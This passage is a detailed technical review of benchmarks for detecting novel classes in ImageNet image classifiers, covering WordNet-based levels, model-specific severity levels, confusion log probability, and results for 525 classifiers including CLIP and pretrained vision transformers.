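Sariyildiz and colleagues built these levels to test transfer, not detection. A transfer test provides labels for the novel classes and measures how useful the old features are for learning them. They took networks trained on ImageNet-1K, left their features unchanged, and trained a new linear classifier on the labelled images of each level. With ResNet-50 features, accuracy was 75.8% on ImageNet-1K itself, then 67.9%, 63.1%, 59.0% and 58.1% on levels 1 to 4, and lower still on level 5. They tested 31 models and found the same general decline.

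A class far from the training classes is harder to learn from existing features but should usually be easier to flag as novel. Level 5 was the hardest level for transfer and would probably be the easiest for detection, so the transfer accuracies cannot be used as a detection curve. The ranking by distance could still be the horizontal axis of a detection curve, with five grades instead of two.

Lower accuracy at the higher levels could also mean that their classes are harder to tell apart for any network. To check this, Sariyildiz and colleagues retrained the whole ResNet-50 on each level and compared its accuracy with that of the version that kept its old features. The retrained network's lead grew with each level, so distance from the known classes explains at least part of the decline.

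Sariyildiz and colleagues also sorted the same 5,000 classes without WordNet, using word2vec, a language model trained here on Wikipedia, to turn each class's name and description into a list of numbers. Accuracy fell less from level to level than with Lin similarity, and they suggest this is because the expert-made hierarchy captures meaning better. But the steeper decline with Lin similarity could also arise because WordNet puts classes that resemble one another into the same level, which makes them harder to tell apart. Neither ranking guarantees visual similarity. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto unfamiliar backgrounds and found that WordNet distance gave a different curve from classifier-based distance.

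A new class may also be missing from the training labels but present in the training images. Sariyildiz and colleagues applied classifiers trained on the new levels to ImageNet-1K images, and the ImageNet-1K classifier to images from level 5. The classifiers made predictions with more than 99% confidence on about 2.7% of the images, and some of these images showed an object from such a class. These cases may matter little for transfer, but it could be reasonable for a detector to classify them as familiar.

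### Holding out whole branches

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, took their novel classes from within ImageNet-1K by removing branches of its hierarchy before training. Removing a branch near the top takes out a whole broad category, so its classes have no close relatives among those that remain, while removing a small branch near the bottom leaves many close relatives. This gave 74 coarse classes from branches starting at levels 3 to 6 of the hierarchy, 101 medium classes from levels 7 to 10, and 54 fine classes from levels 11 to 15. They trained every network from scratch because existing ImageNet networks would already have been trained on the held-out classes.

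Their own classifier makes a series of decisions down the hierarchy, for example from "animal" to "bird" to a particular species. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, and this product can serve as the confidence score. Another score uses the average entropy along the path, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options at each decision. They compared both with the softmax score, ODIN and MOS, a method that divides the classes into groups and adds an "other" option to each. The AUROCs, averaged over three training runs, were:

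| Score | Fine | Medium | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| ODIN | 0.763 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| MOS | 0.747 | 0.740 | 0.871 |
| Path probability | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| Average path entropy | 0.637 | 0.766 | 0.842 |

The fine classes are harder to detect than the coarse ones for every score, but softmax improves mainly between fine and medium, while MOS improves only between medium and coarse. This difference isn't visible in their overall AUROCs, 0.780 and 0.773. Average path entropy does better than softmax on coarse classes and much worse on fine ones. The classifier can probably make the early decisions about an unfamiliar bird with confidence, and averaging over all the decisions dilutes the uncertainty of the last one. The sum of WordNet distances has a similar weakness, since one close relative has little effect on a sum that includes a thousand other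 classes.

Linderman and colleagues also used steps in the hierarchy to measure how wrong an answer is. For a novel image, the correct answer is the most specific remaining category that contains it. If the classifier has never seen a junco, a small songbird, the correct answer is "bird". The error is the number of steps between the given answer and the correct one. They separately count the steps from each of these answers up to their closest shared category. This distinguishes answers that are too specific, such as a known species of bird, from answers that are too vague, such as "animal".

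The classifier could answer at different levels by stopping at a broader category when it was not confident enough to continue. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, one such rule lowered accuracy on known images from 82.75% to 74.46% but barely changed the average error, which went from 0.4045 to 0.4005 steps. The classifier gave more answers that were correct but too broad, while some of its earlier mistakes became broader and so closer to the correct class. Most errors on novel images were instead too specific, because the classifier reached the right category but then continued to one of the known classes below it.

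## Severity levels built from a model's own confidence

WordNet distance gives a novel class the same grade for every classifier, although the classes that are hard to detect may differ between classifiers. Galil and colleagues instead grade each novel class by the confidence it gets from the detector they are testing, so a class that gets high confidence counts as hard. They sort the classes into eleven severity levels, from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), separately for each detector.

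### ImageNet-O and its bias against one network

Galil and colleagues designed this framework in response to an earlier test set, ImageNet-O. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) from novel images that fool a classifier. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those that got a high softmax score. They then picked 2,000 clear images from this group by hand. Some show a *Tyrannosaurus*, which looks much like the known class "triceratops".

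This procedure finds hard images, but it makes the test depend on ResNet-50. When Galil and colleagues ran 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 came last and many others did quite well. ResNet-50 scored low partly because it was used to choose the images. ImageNet-O also contains only hard images, so it can't measure how well a detector performs on easier ones.

The bias is probably only part of the explanation, because networks that weren't used to select the images also detect them poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of novel images in the test, which was 16.7% (2,000 novel images and 10,000 known ones). ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, but the smaller ResNet-18 scored 15.2% and AlexNet, a much older network, scored 15.4%. The best network they list, a vision transformer, scored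 only 24.8%.

### From ImageNet-21K to eleven levels

Galil and colleagues start from ImageNet-21K and remove classes that a detector could reasonably classify as known. They drop the known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, such as "bear", an ancestor of the known class "brown bear". They also drop classes that are part of a known object or contain one, because photographs tend to show both. Pictures of pool balls usually include a pool table, which is a known class. Finally, they drop duplicates such as "hen", which has two WordNet numbers, one of them among the known classes.

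Two more filters are optional because they depend on what the user counts as a different class. One removes animals that only an expert could tell from a known species, such as the viceroy. Galil and colleagues keep the viceroy by default. The other removes man-made objects that look alike but have different uses, such as a cue ball and a ping-pong ball.

Each remaining class must have at least 200 images, and Galil and colleagues pick 200 at random if there are more. The rest of the procedure depends on the detector:

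1. Split the images of each class into 150 for estimating its difficulty and 50 for testing.
2. Average the confidence score κ over the 150 estimation images. This is the severity score of class c: s(c) = (1/150) Σ κ(x).
3. Sort the classes from the lowest severity score to the highest.
4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time. With N classes, this gives N − 999 windows.
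5. Keep the windows at percentiles 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
6. For each level, compute the AUROC of the 50 test images per class against the ImageNet-1K validation images.

The sliding window avoids having to search through about 2.5 × 10¹⁷²² ways to choose 1,000 classes out of 20,000, which would be impossible. It also keeps classes with similar severity scores together.

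As an invented example, take the insect classifier again, with six novel classes and windows of two. Here are the severity scores from two detectors, P and Q:

| Novel class | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gasket | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Teapot | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Spider | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mayfly | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Moth | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Viceroy | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The table lists the classes in P's order, which gives five windows: gasket and teapot; teapot and spider; spider and mayfly; mayfly and moth; moth and viceroy. Three levels are enough for so few windows. Taken at percentiles 0, 50 and 100, P's levels from easiest to hardest are gasket and teapot; spider and mayfly; and moth and viceroy. Q's are mayfly and gasket; spider and moth; and teapot and viceroy. Teapots are among the easiest classes for P but among the hardest for Q, possibly because Q learned to recognize some shiny beetle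 mainly by its reflections.

In the full procedure, the windows start (N − 1,000)/10 classes apart. If N is below 11,000, neighbouring levels share some classes. If N is higher, some classes fall between levels and are not tested.

Ranking the classes on 150 images and testing on the other 50 prevents chance differences in the ranking from lowering the AUROC at the top level. Even among equally difficult classes, some get a high mean by chance and move up the list, but this doesn't affect the scores of their test images. ImageNet-O lacks this safeguard for ResNet-50, which is tested on the same images it was used to select. Chance also has a limited effect on the ranking. Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the mean of 150 of them has a standard error of at most about 0.04. Neighbouring classes in the list may swap places by chance, but an easy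 class is very unlikely to end up among the hardest.

Each confidence score needs its own levels, even if the classifier stays the same. Levels based on softmax collect the classes that are hard for softmax, which could give any other score an unfair advantage, so Galil and colleagues rerun the whole procedure for each score.

### Do detectors agree on what is hard?

Most novel classes fall into every severity level at least once across the 525 classifiers. Galil and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of detecting a class usually varies greatly from model to model.

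This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 525 classifiers give each class many chances to land at an unusual level. Suppose a class has a 90% chance of landing at level 5 and a 1% chance of landing at each of the other ten levels. The chance that it never lands at a given one of those ten is 0.99⁵²⁵, or about 0.5%. It would therefore have at least a 94% chance of reaching all eleven levels, even though about nine classifiers in ten put it at level 5. Real classifiers are not independent, which lowers that figure, but the finding is still compatible with considerable agreement. The correlation between different classifiers' orderings of the classes would be more informative.

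There is better evidence that the difficulty of single images varies between training runs. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 five times from different random starting points. They ranked novel images from CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 other classes, by the percentage of known test images that the network scored as more familiar. With ordinary training, an image's rank had an average standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points between runs. An image that fools one network may therefore be easy for another trained the same way, which supports the complaint about ImageNet-O. Whole classes should vary less, because the variation partly averages out over their images.

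Some classes reach level 10 for most or even all of the 525 classifiers, and Galil and colleagues give the viceroy butterfly as an example. Biologists think viceroys and monarchs evolved to resemble each other, which helps keep predators away from both. Every classifier labelled most viceroys as monarchs. That alone would not make the class hard to detect, because a detector could still flag the images if the classifier's confidence were low. At level 10, the confidence is high as well. A class can also reach level 10 because some of its images are mislabelled and actually show a known class.

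### Comparing two detectors at level 10

Suppose detector P has an AUROC of 0.65 at its level 10 and detector Q has 0.60 at its own level 10. The two figures were measured on different classes, so P isn't obviously better. Galil and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that, to compare a fish and a monkey on what is hardest for each, one should make the fish climb and the monkey swim. They also offer a proof that the result carries over to a shared set of classes.

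Write H(P) for the 1,000 classes at P's level 10 and H(Q) for those at Q's. P does better on its own hardest classes than Q does on its own:

AUROC(P, H(P)) > AUROC(Q, H(Q))

Since H(P) holds the hardest classes for P, P must do at least as well on any other 1,000 classes, including Q's:

AUROC(P, H(Q)) ≥ AUROC(P, H(P))

Together, these give

AUROC(P, H(Q)) > AUROC(Q, H(Q))

so P beats Q on the classes that are hardest for Q. The proof ignores estimation error. Galil and colleagues add that a mirror-image argument works at level 0, where the winner would also be better on its own easiest classes. Neither argument covers levels 1 to 9, and the one for level 10 leaves open which detector does better on H(P).

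The second step is the weak one because it assumes that the 1,000 classes with the highest mean confidence are also the 1,000 with the lowest AUROC. AUROC depends on how the novel scores rank against the known ones, and mean confidence doesn't determine that ranking.

For a counterexample, suppose P gives every known image a score of 0.7. Half the images of novel class X score 0.95 and the other half 0.15, so the mean is 0.55. All images of novel class Y score 0.6. Y has the higher mean, so it counts as harder than X. But all of Y's images score below the known ones, so P detects Y perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for X is only 0.5, because half its images score above the known ones.

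This can also reverse the comparison between detectors. Suppose Q gives known images 0.7 as well. It gives 80% of X's images 0.6 and the rest 0.8, and it gives all of Y's images 0.3. With windows of a single class, the results are:

| Detector | Mean confidence on X | AUROC on X | Mean confidence on Y | AUROC on Y | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | Y |
| Q | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1 | X |

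Q is much better than P on X and equally good on Y. The proof wrongly implies that P is better on X, because at the hardest level P gets an AUROC of 1 and Q gets 0.8.

The example also works when known images have different scores. If the share of known images scoring below s is s⁴, so that half score above 0.84, P's AUROC is 0.59 on X and 0.87 on Y, and Y still has the higher mean. Softmax scores for known images cluster near 1, so raising a novel image's score from 0.9 to 0.99 may move it past many known images, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 moves it past few, even though the second change raises the mean more.

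Mean confidence also depends on the scale of the score. Squaring all of P's scores preserves their order, so every AUROC stays the same. But the mean becomes 0.46 for X and 0.36 for Y, so X now counts as harder.

The proof works if, for any two classes, the one with the higher mean confidence has at least as large a share of its images above every threshold. Real classes won't all meet this condition, but exceptions should matter less in groups of 1,000. Galil and colleagues found that AUROC falls with severity for all their classifiers, so mean confidence is evidently a decent guide for groups of that size. But the proof requires the 1,000 classes at level 10 to give the lowest AUROC of any 1,000, and they don't show this.

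Sorting the classes by AUROC instead of average confidence would fix this, with each class's AUROC computed on its 150 estimation images. Because the pooled AUROC is the mean of the per-class AUROCs, the 1,000 classes with the lowest values would be the hardest possible group, apart from sampling error. Rescaling the scores would also no longer change the levels. The image ranks that Winkens and colleagues use would work equally well, since their average over a class is its AUROC as a percentage.

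### How far the grading is circular

Grading a detector's test by the detector's own confidence is somewhat circular. The procedure sorts classes by confidence, so AUROC will almost inevitably fall from level 0 to level 10. That fall mostly confirms that the sorting worked, whereas a falling curve with genetic or WordNet distance is a finding, because the distance might have had nothing to do with detection. Severity levels also can't explain why a class is hard, and nobody can assign a class a level before collecting pictures of it and running the detector on them.

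Building the levels from a model's own confidence does not determine the height or steepness of the curve. A detector could still do well at level 10, or its curve could be nearly flat because all novel classes are about equally hard for it. The levels also show which classes are hardest for a detector. The viceroy is among the hardest for many classifiers, a result the method did not guarantee.

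The average over all levels also allows a fairly clean comparison between detectors. If exactly 11,000 novel classes passed the filters, the eleven windows would contain each class once, whatever order the detector put them in. The average of the eleven AUROCs would then equal the pooled AUROC over all 11,000 classes, and those classes are the same for every detector. With a different number of classes, the two values are only approximately equal.

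Single levels are harder to compare across detectors. Two detectors could have identical curves even if one fails on butterflies and the other on hardware. Galil and colleagues suggest that users look at the levels that fit their tolerance for risk, perhaps the median for an entertainment app and level 10 for a medical one. That is a sensible way to find out how badly one detector can do, but it is less useful for choosing between detectors, since the butterflies in a survey might be at level 10 for one and level 6 for the other. The survey's organisers would do better to compare both detectors directly on those butterflies.

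### Confusion log probability

Another option is to take the confidence from separate networks, so that every detector faces the same grades. Winkens and colleagues do this with a measure they call *confusion log probability*. They train an ensemble of classifiers on the known and novel classes together, with labels for all of them. They then show the ensemble new images of a novel class and measure how much probability still goes to the known classes. If p(k | x) is the probability of class k for image x, averaged over the ensemble, and the novel class c has n test images, then

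CLP(c) = log [ (1/n) Σ over images x, Σ over known classes k, p(k | x) ]

A value close to zero means the ensemble often confuses the class with known ones, so the class is near. An ordinary classifier cannot produce this number, because it has no outputs for novel classes and its probabilities for the known ones always add up to 1.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Winkens and colleagues trained five ResNet-34 networks on 486 classes, including those of CIFAR-100, house numbers, scenes from Places365 and random noise. Leopards had a CLP of −1.93, meaning the networks assigned about 14.5% of the probability to the known classes, which include cats and dogs. Oak trees had a CLP of −5.34, or about 0.5%.

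The detectors under test never see the novel classes in training. Only the ensemble does, and its CLP scores give every detector the same horizontal axis. Winkens and colleagues used this axis to test contrastive training, in which a network also learns to tell each training image from all the others, whatever their classes. The network should therefore learn details that it doesn't need for telling the known classes apart. Their full method raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.811 to 0.929, with the largest gain, 0.18, for images with a CLP between −5 and 0. Separate severity levels for the two networks would have made this comparison less direct, because the same level might have contained different classes for each network.

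The network trained on cars and trucks often failed to flag pickup trucks and buses as new, even with contrastive training. The ensemble also confused these classes most, although it was trained on labelled examples of them.

The measure's main weakness also comes from those labelled examples. An ensemble trained on viceroys may learn to recognize them by the black line on the hindwing and rarely confuse them with monarchs. The viceroy would then get a low CLP, although a classifier trained without viceroys would still label it a monarch. CLP measures how hard two classes are to tell apart after training on both, which may be considerably easier than detecting a class that was absent from training.

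The measure is also less informative for the classes farthest from the training classes. The ensemble recognizes house numbers and scenes almost perfectly, so their order depends on tiny probabilities, and Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only as reliable as those probabilities. Using it on a collection as large as ImageNet-21K would also take a lot of computation, because it requires training several networks on all the novel classes.

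CLP values from different experiments may not be comparable. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, used three ResNet-18 networks and a different formula. Theirs gives the probability of one known class at a time, averaged over all the novel images, whereas Winkens and colleagues add up the known classes. Spreading the same total evenly over 100 known classes instead of ten lowers each value by ln(10), or about 2.3. The ranges for the two CIFAR sets differ accordingly:

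| Known classes | Novel classes | Winkens and colleagues | Keshtmand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | −4.80 to −3.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | −7.74 to −4.94 |

Winkens and colleagues call the first pair a mixture of near and far and the second pair near, while Keshtmand and colleagues label them the other way around. They also chose their cutoff between near and far, −6.5, by hand, which turned a graded measure back into bins.

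## What the severity curves of 525 classifiers showed

Galil and colleagues built severity levels for 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers from the public collections torchvision and timm. With the softmax score, AUROC fell at level 10 to what they describe as near chance. The best classifier at every level was ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, which is a type of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

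They also tried four other confidence scores and built new levels for each. Two of these were max-logit and ODIN. The entropy score counts an image as more familiar if the classifier concentrates its probability on a few classes. MC dropout runs the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, averages the probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. A leaderboard page, HyperAI's *Classification On Imagenet C Ood Class Out Of*, lists the AUROCs of ViT-L/32-384, which closely match the percentage gains in the original study:

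| Score | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.9915 | 0.9293 | 0.7000 |
| MC dropout | 0.9947 | 0.9478 | 0.7120 |
| Entropy | 0.9948 | 0.9514 | 0.7332 |
| ODIN | 0.9955 | 0.9589 | 0.7635 |
| Max-logit | 0.9958 | 0.9632 | 0.7748 |

ViT-L/32-384 with max-logit was the best detector in the study. If its scores for known and novel images were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would also accept about 2% of novel images at level 0, 19% at level 5 and 72% at level 10.

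Some of the drop at level 10 may come from images that contain a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from this benchmark and, leaving out unclear cases, found a known class in 38.2% of them. Some novel classes overlap with known ones by definition, such as "orange tree" with the known class "orange". In other images, a known object appears in the background.

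If all the images with a known object scored like ordinary known images, a detector that was perfect on the rest would get a pooled AUROC of only about 0.81 (0.382 × 0.5 + 0.618 × 1). But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.966 on 10,350 of the benchmark's images, using a newer classifier, EVA02-L, and the best of 21 scores. Most images with a known object must therefore score lower than ordinary known images, perhaps because the object is small.

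The ones that do score high will tend to fall in the top severity levels. If 30% of the images at level 10 scored like known images, the ViT's max-logit AUROC of 0.775 would correspond to 0.89 on the other 70%. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not break their sample down by severity level, so the real correction could be larger or smaller.

### Where a different score helps

ODIN raised the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. Galil and colleagues conclude that it barely helps this classifier on easy classes but helps a lot on hard ones. However, these are relative changes in AUROC, which has little room to rise at level 0. The formula AUROC = Φ(d / √2) converts each AUROC to a separation d between known and novel scores, measured in standard deviations. ODIN increases this separation by 0.32 at level 0, 0.38 at level 5 and 0.27 at level 10, and max-logit increases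 it by 0.35, 0.45 and 0.33. By this measure, each score helps this classifier about equally at all three levels. At level 0, ODIN also cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs almost in half, from 0.85% to 0.45%.

The ceiling can't explain why ODIN made some other classifiers worse. ODIN improved most classifiers, but for some its effect became less favourable as severity increased. ODIN's settings may be partly responsible. Galil and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and a very small pixel shift for all classifiers, after choosing these values on just seven of them. They expect tuning ODIN for a particular classifier and severity level to give better results.

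Max-logit varied even more between classifiers. It made detection worse for most of them, but it helped vision transformers in general and was the best score for ViT-L/32-384. So the advantage that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found for max-logit with 1,000 classes doesn't hold for every network. Entropy beat softmax for the median classifier at every level except 7, 8 and 9. MC dropout helped most at low severity, and most of its gain came from using entropy rather than from the 30 runs. On ViT-L/32-384, MC dropout did slightly worse than plain entropy at all three levels in the table.

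### Pretraining and distillation

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in one training method. One method was pretraining on ImageNet-21K, in which the network learns that larger set of classes before training on the 1,000 known ones. Another was knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the output probabilities of another network, its teacher.

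Pretraining and distillation both improved detection on average. Pretraining gave the larger gain at levels 0 to 3, and distillation did at most levels above 3. A test set with only hard classes, such as ImageNet-O, would have shown only the advantage of distillation. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made little difference.

The ceiling on AUROC is unlikely to have caused this crossover, because it limits both methods at the same level. But the pairs that differ in pretraining may use different architectures from the pairs that differ in distillation, which could explain part of the crossover. Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation helps. One possibility is that the teacher's probabilities show which known classes resemble one another, so the student learns to be less certain about images that lie between them.

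Architecture alone did not determine the results either. Some vision transformers did better than every other type of network, even after accounting for size, but others trained differently did not, even some trained on a similar amount of data. Larger networks were usually better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and AUROC at level 5. This correlation was 0.91 within the vision transformers but strongly negative in three other families. Many families contain only a few networks.

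### CLIP's advantage disappears on hard classes

CLIP is a network trained on hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web. It converts images and phrases into vectors, so that a picture and a matching description end up close together. Galil and colleagues gave it the names of the 1,000 known classes. They used an image's highest cosine similarity to any name, a measure that depends only on the angle between two vectors, as the confidence score. CLIP needs no training on ImageNet-1K for this, which makes it a *zero-shot* detector.

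The best CLIP network had a higher average AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other classifiers, but its lead shrank as severity increased, and at level 10 it fell below the median. CLIP also lost its lead in a comparison of three ResNet-50 networks, one trained by CLIP's method, one on ImageNet-1K in the usual way and one partly on unlabelled images. The CLIP network was ahead up to level 6 and behind after that, so the crossover doesn't come from a difference in architecture.

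Galil and colleagues suggest that the class names are responsible, though they did not test this. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may match a picture of a viceroy to the name of the monarch. It might do this even with butterflies that look quite different, which an ordinary classifier would be less likely to confuse.

A later experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues agrees with CLIP's weakness at high severity. They collected 655 mislabelled images from the ImageNet-1K validation set that showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. Somewhat more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, eight zero-shot models like CLIP accepted between 72% and 87% of these images, each using its best score. Eight ordinary classifiers did somewhat better, accepting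 between 64% and 80%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then gave the zero-shot models the correct names of the novel classes as alternatives. They scored each image by how much of its total similarity went to the known names. The average share of novel images accepted fell from 77.8% to 13.8%, and the share for the smallest CLIP model from 87.0% to 33.6%.

Adding the correct names would not have helped this much if the names were too alike for these models to tell apart. The result fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which an image of a viceroy matches "monarch butterfly" mainly because no better name is available. A real detector would not know the correct names in advance. When a language model instead suggested 20 similar classes for each known class, the zero-shot models still accepted 58.6% of the novel images on average.

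CLIP's good average also depends on the mixture of classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two zero-shot CLIP models on 64 novel classes whose images they had checked by hand. The better model reached an average AUROC of 0.811, about the same as the 0.815 that an ordinary ResNet-50 reached with its softmax score. They did not test the CLIP network that did best in the study by Galil and colleagues.

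### Do the best classifiers stay the best?

Galil and colleagues report that the ranking of classifiers tends to stay similar across severity levels, so testing a few levels is usually enough to choose one. They ranked all 525 classifiers at each level and calculated the Spearman correlation between every two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation. Here are the correlations between five of the levels:

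| | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.690 | 0.376 |
| Level 5 | 0.846 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.576 |
| Level 8 | 0.787 | 0.963 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.675 |
| Level 9 | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.812 |
| Level 10 | 0.376 | 0.576 | 0.675 | 0.812 | 1 |

Neighbouring levels correlate above 0.8, and above 0.96 except for levels 9 and 10. The claim holds well for levels 0 to 8, where no two levels correlate below 0.787, but not for level 10. Levels 0 and 10 have a correlation of 0.376. If their rankings are related roughly as two normally distributed variables would be, two randomly chosen classifiers keep their order from level 0 to level 10 only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Level 5, the median difficulty, gives the same order as level 10 only about 70% of the time.

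Random error in the AUROCs is probably not the main reason. With 50,000 known images and 50,000 novel ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is only about 0.002. Known objects in the novel images could matter more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road in which a vision transformer confidently recognizes a roadside pole, a known class. This counts as a mistake in the evaluation, while a weaker ResNet-50 scores better because it overlooks the pole. If such images are common at level 10, they would lower the ranks of good classifiers there.

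Anyone choosing a classifier to detect difficult classes should therefore test it on difficult classes, since results at an easy or medium level are a poor substitute. The correlations apply only to the softmax score. Using another score can change how the classifiers rank, as max-logit did by improving detection for vision transformers and worsening it for most other networks.

### Accuracy and the ranking of errors

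Of the properties that Galil and colleagues examined, accuracy on the known classes was the best predictor of detection at most levels. Its rank correlation with AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8 but dropped at levels 9 and 10. At level 10 the best predictor was how well a classifier ranks its own errors, measured as the probability that it gives a higher confidence score to a known image it classifies correctly than to one it classifies wrongly.

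Vaze and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, since accuracy and detection correlated more strongly on their Hard classes than on their Easy ones. But their Hard classes are much easier than level 10. A ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.728 on them, higher than the best of the 525 classifiers reached at level 10 with softmax.

A short calculation shows how accuracy and the ranking of errors both enter into detection. Let a be the accuracy on known images. The AUROC is then an average over correctly and wrongly classified known images:

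AUROC = a × P(correct known > novel) + (1 − a) × P(wrong known > novel)

Here P(correct known > novel) is the probability that a correctly classified known image scores higher than a novel one. At level 0, novel images probably score below most of the classifier's errors, so both probabilities are high and the ranking of errors matters little. On harder classes, novel images may score about the same as the errors. In that case the first probability equals R, the measure of how well the classifier ranks its errors, and the second is 0.5:

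AUROC = a × R + (1 − a) / 2

With an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives 0.78 when R is 0.85 and 0.82 when R is 0.90. At level 10 most AUROCs are well below these values, so the novel images must score even higher than typical errors, and the formula no longer applies exactly. Still, a classifier that is often very confident in its mistakes will probably also be confident when it labels a viceroy as a monarch.

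Among the 20% most accurate classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to 0.34–0.43. Some decline is expected in a group chosen for similar accuracy. But the correlation between the ranking of errors and detection rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.54–0.77. The ranking of errors is therefore more useful for choosing among classifiers that are already accurate, and measuring it requires no novel images.

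### Classifiers that have already seen the novel classes

A classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already seen most or all of the benchmark's novel classes, with labels, and probably many of the test images too. The classes are novel only because they are missing from the final list of 1,000. Galil and colleagues do not discuss this overlap, although it affects the comparison of pretraining methods and the results for ViT-L/32-384, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

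Their paired comparison measures the total effect of pretraining. Part of this effect may come from generally better features, which would also help with classes the network has never seen, and the rest from having learned these particular classes. The experiment can't separate the two because it includes no novel classes from outside ImageNet-21K.

Exposure is unlikely to fully explain the vision transformers' results, because one of the successful training recipes that Galil and colleagues cite uses no pretraining. Exposure also doesn't guarantee detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seal images as a fur seal. But a vision transformer that was pretrained on the same classes, then trained on ImageNet-1K and used with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the fur seals as known, often confusing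 them with sea lions.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect of exposure more directly. Of their 64 novel classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21K classes and nine do not. They give results for seven architectures both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Averaged over the seven, pretraining reduced the share of novel images accepted by this many percentage points, with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images:

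| Score | 9 classes outside ImageNet-21K | 55 classes overlapping with it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Max-logit | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |

They conclude that overlap makes no substantial difference to the effect of pretraining, but the softmax results suggest that it might. With softmax, pretraining helped about twice as much on the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K, and it helped more on them for all seven architectures. With the Mahalanobis score, it helped more on the other classes. Nine classes are too few to settle the matter, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups differ in difficulty. Still, pretraining helped with classes outside ImageNet-21K under all three scores, so prior exposure probably accounts for only part of its benefit.

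The effect of exposure may also depend on whether the pretraining used labels. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. They tested detection on ImageNet classes from the pretraining and on unfamiliar images. On the unfamiliar images, a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels performed about as well as one pretrained without them (using MoCo v2), with softmax AUROCs of 0.903 and 0.876 on one set of scenes. On 30 of the pretraining classes, the network pretrained with labels reached 0.958, while the one pretrained without them reached only 0.694.

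Miyai and colleagues think that training with labels gathers each class into a compact group of features, which can lie outside the regions that the new layer assigns to known classes. Without labels, the images of a class are more spread out, and some fall into those regions. CLIP did poorly in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.611. Galil and colleagues also found that CLIP became a mediocre detector after they trained a new last layer for it. The evidence is indirect, since for most of the 525 classifiers training continued throughout the network, and CIFAR-10 images are much smaller and blurrier than ImageNet images.

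The shape of the severity curve doesn't show the effect of exposure either. If a network that has already learned to recognize viceroys flags them well, the procedure moves them to an easier level and puts another class in their place at level 10. The gain there could then be small even if exposure had solved the original problem.

The 525 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, but newer classifiers have often been trained on ImageNet-21K labels too. One example is EVA02-L, which Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on the benchmark's images in 2026. They pooled the images instead of dividing them into severity levels, so their result doesn't show whether newer classifiers have flatter curves. A cleaner test would be to remove a random half of the novel classes from ImageNet-21K before pretraining, then compare detection on the two halves.

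## Grading single images by their distance in CLIP features

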